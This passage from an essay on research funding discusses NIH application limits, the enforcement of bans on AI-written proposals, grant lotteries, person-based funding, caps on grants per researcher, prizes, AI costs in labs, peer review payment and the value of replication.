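Applications reached a record after the limit took effect. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), reviewers handled 33,640 applications for the May 2026 council meeting. By September, NIH had more than 35,000 under review for the next January, with small-business applications still to come. To cope, NIH told most review committees to discuss only 30 to 35% of applications instead of about half.

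NIH doesn't attribute the increase in applications to AI. Another good explanation is that the agency made fewer awards in both 2025 and 2026, and took longer to make them, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Researchers who lose a grant usually apply again. UC Davis warns that the limit on applications is hardest on staff whose salaries come from grants, because they need to send more applications when funders approve fewer.

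The ban on AI-written proposals is harder to enforce. NIH doesn't define "substantially developed", and detectors make mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest applications would lead to about 350 false accusations in a round of 35,000. A lenient detector wouldn't deter many people. In the invented field, a weak researcher who has an AI write the proposal spends 20 hours for an expected reward worth 200 hours, as long as others obey the rule. If the penalty for getting caught is equivalent to losing 600 hours, NIH would have to catch 30% of offenders to remove the incentive to cheat.

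Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, was less strict with applicants in its September 2024 policy. They may use generative AI responsibly, but reviewers may not use it to assess proposals. The European Commission received 17,058 applications for its Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships in 2025, 65% more than the year before. Europe was also trying to recruit scientists from the United States that year, so AI is again only one possible cause.

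Limits have spread beyond funders. The preprint archive arXiv now caps submissions at two a month, according to Lemire (2026), in *Research paper overload*.

### What competition for grants costs

Competitions for project grants were wasteful before AI. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom used contest theory to compare the science that grants pay for with the science that applicants give up to write proposals. They found that the two can be about equal, especially when funders can support only a few applicants. If universities also reward people simply for winning grants, a competition can reduce the total amount of science done.

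The invented field illustrates why. Before AI, applicants spent 10,000 hours competing for 50 grants that were worth 20,000 hours to them. If there were only ten grants, 40 strong researchers would find it worth applying, and they would spend 4,000 hours on proposals, which is all the ten grants are worth to them. This leaves out the research's value to other people, and writing a proposal also helps researchers plan. But the calculation does mean that low success rates, such as those American researchers now face, waste a larger share of the money.

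The waste would be easier to accept if reviewers chose well, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Big names or big ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after adjusting for the applicants' records. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, all of which NIH had eventually funded. Reviewers of the same application agreed with each other no more than reviewers of different applications did.

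Both results can be true if reviewers' judgments contain some information and a lot of noise. The information is visible in averages over thousands of grants, but it helps little in choosing between two good applications. Both studies also predate LLMs, so the reviewers were reading proposals that still took a lot of work to write.

In August 2026, NIH asked for comments on showing applicants one of three categories, "Most competitive", "Competitive" or "Not Discussed", instead of their scores. Only staff would see the scores. *Academy Update* (2026), a briefing from an association of radiology researchers, raises concerns about transparency and political influence. Small differences in scores mean little, which is a reason to use broad categories. But when many applications share a category, someone still has to choose among them, and applicants would find it harder to tell whether politics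 had influenced the choice.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals, sometimes fund the few best outright, and draw lots among the rest. Gross and Bergstrom suggest this as one way to reduce waste, because an applicant gains nothing by polishing a proposal beyond the standard for entering the draw.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer grants since 2013. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for Explorer grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% supported a lottery and 37% opposed it. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. This counts against Gross and Bergstrom's argument, though it comes from one small program whose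 applicants still had to get past the reviewers.

Lotteries have another problem when proposals take little effort to write, because each extra application is another ticket. If one proposal has a 10% chance of winning, six give a 47% chance of winning at least once. A lottery therefore needs to limit how many applications each person can submit much more than an ordinary competition does, and that limit probably has to be lower than NIH's limit of six.

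### Funding people for longer

Another option is to choose good researchers and let them decide what to work on. The best-known evidence is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity. HHMI funded biomedical scientists for five years at a time, renewed most of them even if early work had failed, and let them change direction freely. NIH grants were shorter, set out the work in advance and were hard to renew after a failure.

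"Incentives and Creativity" compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but worked mostly on NIH grants. It gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments. HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited earlier work. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops suggests that they took greater risks.

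The study's main weakness is selection. HHMI's judges picked people they expected to do well, and may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, which weighting can't correct for. HHMI also paid generously, so some of the effect may come from more money instead of more freedom. Everyone in the comparison was already among the most successful young biologists in the country, so the study is weak evidence about giving the same freedom to an average researcher.

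Funding people also depends on track records, and LLMs make those easier to build too. A strong record from before 2023 is still convincing because the researcher had to build it without LLMs. Younger researchers can't produce that kind of evidence, however good they are, so a funder that moves from proposals to records will tend to favor established researchers.

That tendency was strong even before LLMs. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early-career grant with others who had narrowly missed one on nearly identical scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding, with the first grant serving as a credential even though winning it had been close to luck.

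### Spreading the money more widely

NIH is considering a limit on how many research project grants one person can hold. NIH's *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026) cites studies that find diminishing returns as one researcher's funding grows, and gives these estimates of what each limit would free for others:

| Most grants per researcher | Money freed | Share of project grant funds | Grants for other researchers |
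|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

A limit of two grants per principal investigator would take money from the 10.7% who had three or more in fiscal 2025. Diminishing returns justify the limit only if the researchers who receive that money use it better than the large laboratories would have. Average returns can't show whether they would, because the new recipients would be researchers who miss out on funding under present rules.

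NIH received nearly 3,300 comments, according to its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). About 40% opposed the limit, 27% supported it and 32% had mixed views. Commenters on all sides pointed out that a laboratory head could put a colleague's name on a grant and keep control of the work. About 750 suggested limiting dollars instead of grants, which would at least stop people from merging three small grants into one large one. NIH had not made a decision by August.

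The NIH has already moved money toward newcomers in another way. In fiscal 2026 it gave a record 1,648 early-career researchers their first major grant, 25% above the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). The total number of grants fell, so the number going to established researchers must have fallen by even more. The average age at a first major grant rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025.

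### Prizes and block grants

A funder can avoid judging people by paying for results. The largest recent test is a fund for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia. Donors committed $1.5 billion to subsidize doses that met set standards. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The program had no comparison group. Companies had also nearly finished the vaccines when it started, so it is better evidence that such payments speed up manufacturing than that they produce discoveries.

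Payment for results has always put the risk on the researcher, which was Arrow's objection. AI weakens that objection where it makes attempts cheap. Few people can afford to gamble $100,000 on a one-in-ten chance of a prize, but many could gamble $5,000. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof at almost no cost, so a funder could pay for proofs without relying on anyone's reputation. But the companies with the most computing power would win most of the prizes, and a prize does nothing to train students.

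Block grants let universities choose whom to fund. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) surveyed Japanese researchers about how they had funded particular papers. Papers with competitive funding were more novel on average than those with block funding, but only among high-status researchers, such as senior men. Among junior researchers and women, papers with competitive funding were less novel. These findings are consistent with the idea that only researchers with a reputation can risk proposing something unusual, but they don't prove that the funding caused the difference, because researchers may submit their safest ideas to competitions and use block grants for their strangest.

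How vulnerable a block grant is to AI-generated papers depends on how the government divides it. A formula that counts papers, like the ones Australia introduced in the 1990s, would now reward whoever generates the most text. Panels that read a few works from each department are much less vulnerable.

| Method | What the funder relies on | Can AI fake it cheaply? | Whom it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
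| Project grants | Proposals and records | Yes | Known names, when proposals look alike |
| Partial lottery | Proposals that meet a minimum standard | Yes, and extra entries help | Nobody, once past the reviewers |
| Long-term funding of people | Records, references and interviews | Papers yes, live interviews less so | The already famous |
| Prizes | Results that pass a test | No, if the test is sound | People with money and computing |
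| Block grants by formula | Counts of papers or citations | Yes | Universities that publish the most |
| Block grants by expert panel | A few works, read closely | Less easily | Universities with strong past work |

No method in the table avoids both problems completely. A reasonable mix would use prizes where a test is reliable, and lotteries with strict limits for small grants to newcomers. Interviews take too much time for every small grant, but they are worth the time for the few awards that last many years.

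### A postdoc or computing

A researcher who has won a grant must then decide how much of it to spend on people. Nature's *AI bills can be as big as a postdoc salary* reports that James Zou, who develops AI for biomedicine at Stanford, has spent "well over US$100,000" on AI. A new postdoc on an NIH stipend costs about $76,000 a year, including insurance and expenses.

Most researchers spend far less. *Cost and Budget*, a guide to AI tools for researchers, puts a productive setup at $100 to $200 a month and suggests budgeting about $1,700 a year. For the seven people in the invented laboratory, that comes to about $12,000, or 1.2% of its $1 million budget. At this level, nobody has to choose between AI and a postdoc. Laboratories that run many AI agents at once do face that choice. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group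 at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that the group's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees". Nvidia's researchers build AI, however, so a biology department is unlikely to spend more on computing than on staff any time soon.

Federal rules let American grants pay for AI if the cost is reasonable and the AI benefits the project. Under the 2024 revision, universities charge overheads on services and salaries but not on equipment that costs $10,000 or more. At an overhead rate of 50%, $20,000 of AI services takes $30,000 from a grant, while a $20,000 server takes $20,000. Laboratories therefore have a reason to buy hardware even when renting would be cheaper before overheads. The rules favor neither AI services nor a postdoc's salary over the other, since both carry overheads.

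Many researchers pay for AI themselves. In a publisher's March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions, 41.3% paid for their main AI tool out of their own pocket, 45.4% used a free one, and only 11.1% had an institution that paid. The Japanese series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the lives of bioscientists?"), which reports these figures, points out that paying out of pocket would be unthinkable for chemicals or analysis software.

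If better models lead to better proposals, researchers who can pay for them have an advantage unrelated to their ideas. AI companies subsidize some researchers. Anthropic offers up to $30,000 in credits for scientific projects, according to the British charity Rosetrees (2026), but the company decides who gets them. Public funders could instead buy access for everyone. Subscriptions at $1,700 each for the nearly 600,000 full-time American graduate students in science, engineering and health would cost about $1 billion a year, a little under 1% of what universities spend on research. This would equalize access for ordinary use, but not for uses that cost $100,000.

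Faster analysis doesn't create jobs for postdocs either. A later installment of the Japanese series argues that the number of permanent posts depends on what universities and grants can pay, so a postdoc who works twice as fast is no more likely to get one. It also asks whether laboratory heads will keep the same number of postdocs once AI takes over the analysis and drafting, or hire fewer and buy more chemicals.

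### Reviewing, replication and data

When papers are plentiful, some work that scientists have long treated as a favor or a chore becomes scarce, most clearly peer review. Journals mostly don't pay for it, and researchers already spent more than 100 million hours on it in 2020.

Paying reviewers has a modest effect. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Christopher Cotton and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250. About 53% of them accepted the invitation, compared with 48% of those offered nothing, and the paid reviewers finished about a day sooner. Because the journal has to pay everyone who accepts, including people who would have reviewed for free, it would pay about $13,250 per 100 invitations to gain five reviewers, or $2,650 for each additional one.

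That makes small payments an expensive way to find more reviewers, but the case for salaries is different. At $250 for six hours' work, the world's reviewing would cost more than $4 billion a year. Much of that money would pay explicitly for work that researchers already do on salaries universities and grants provide for other things. A full-time reviewer could also rerun an analysis or check the data, which volunteers reviewing in their spare time rarely do.

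AI may take over part of the work of reviewing papers. In the publisher's survey, 23.5% of researchers said they used AI every time or nearly every time they reviewed a paper. If reviewers give a paper to the same kind of model that wrote it, the editor gets little independent judgment and could have used the model directly.

Repeating a study to see whether its result holds, called replication, becomes more valuable as papers become less reliable. Suppose a follow-up project costs $1 million and is worth $3 million if an earlier result is true, but nothing if it is false. A replication costs $100,000 and would show clearly whether the result is true.

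| Chance that the earlier result is true | Expected gain without replication | Expected gain with replication | Value added by replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.4 million | $1.5 million | $0.1 million |
| 40% | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |

In the table, halving the chance that a result is true makes replicating it five times as valuable. Researchers get little career credit for replications, because the rule of priority gives the credit to whoever was first. Someone who repeats studies for a living therefore needs a salary that doesn't depend on new findings. NIH has announced a program called R3PEATS to support research and training in reproducibility, and plans an office to study how science works. The table also implies that NIH should choose carefully which results to replicate, because a replication adds nothing if nobody intends to build on the result, which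 is true of a great many papers.

Collecting data may be the strongest candidate for more paid posts, because AI has changed it least. The Japanese series cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 show traces of LLM writing. It contrasts this with an audience vote at a London meeting of about 300 people from drug companies and regulators in April 2026, in which only 1% chose laboratory experiments as an area where AI was creating value. The vote is hardly rigorous evidence, and the two figures measure different things. But the researchers in Google's survey also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which more proposals won't clear. Laboratories would need technicians to run the experiments and curators to keep the data usable by others, and short project grants are a poor way to pay either.
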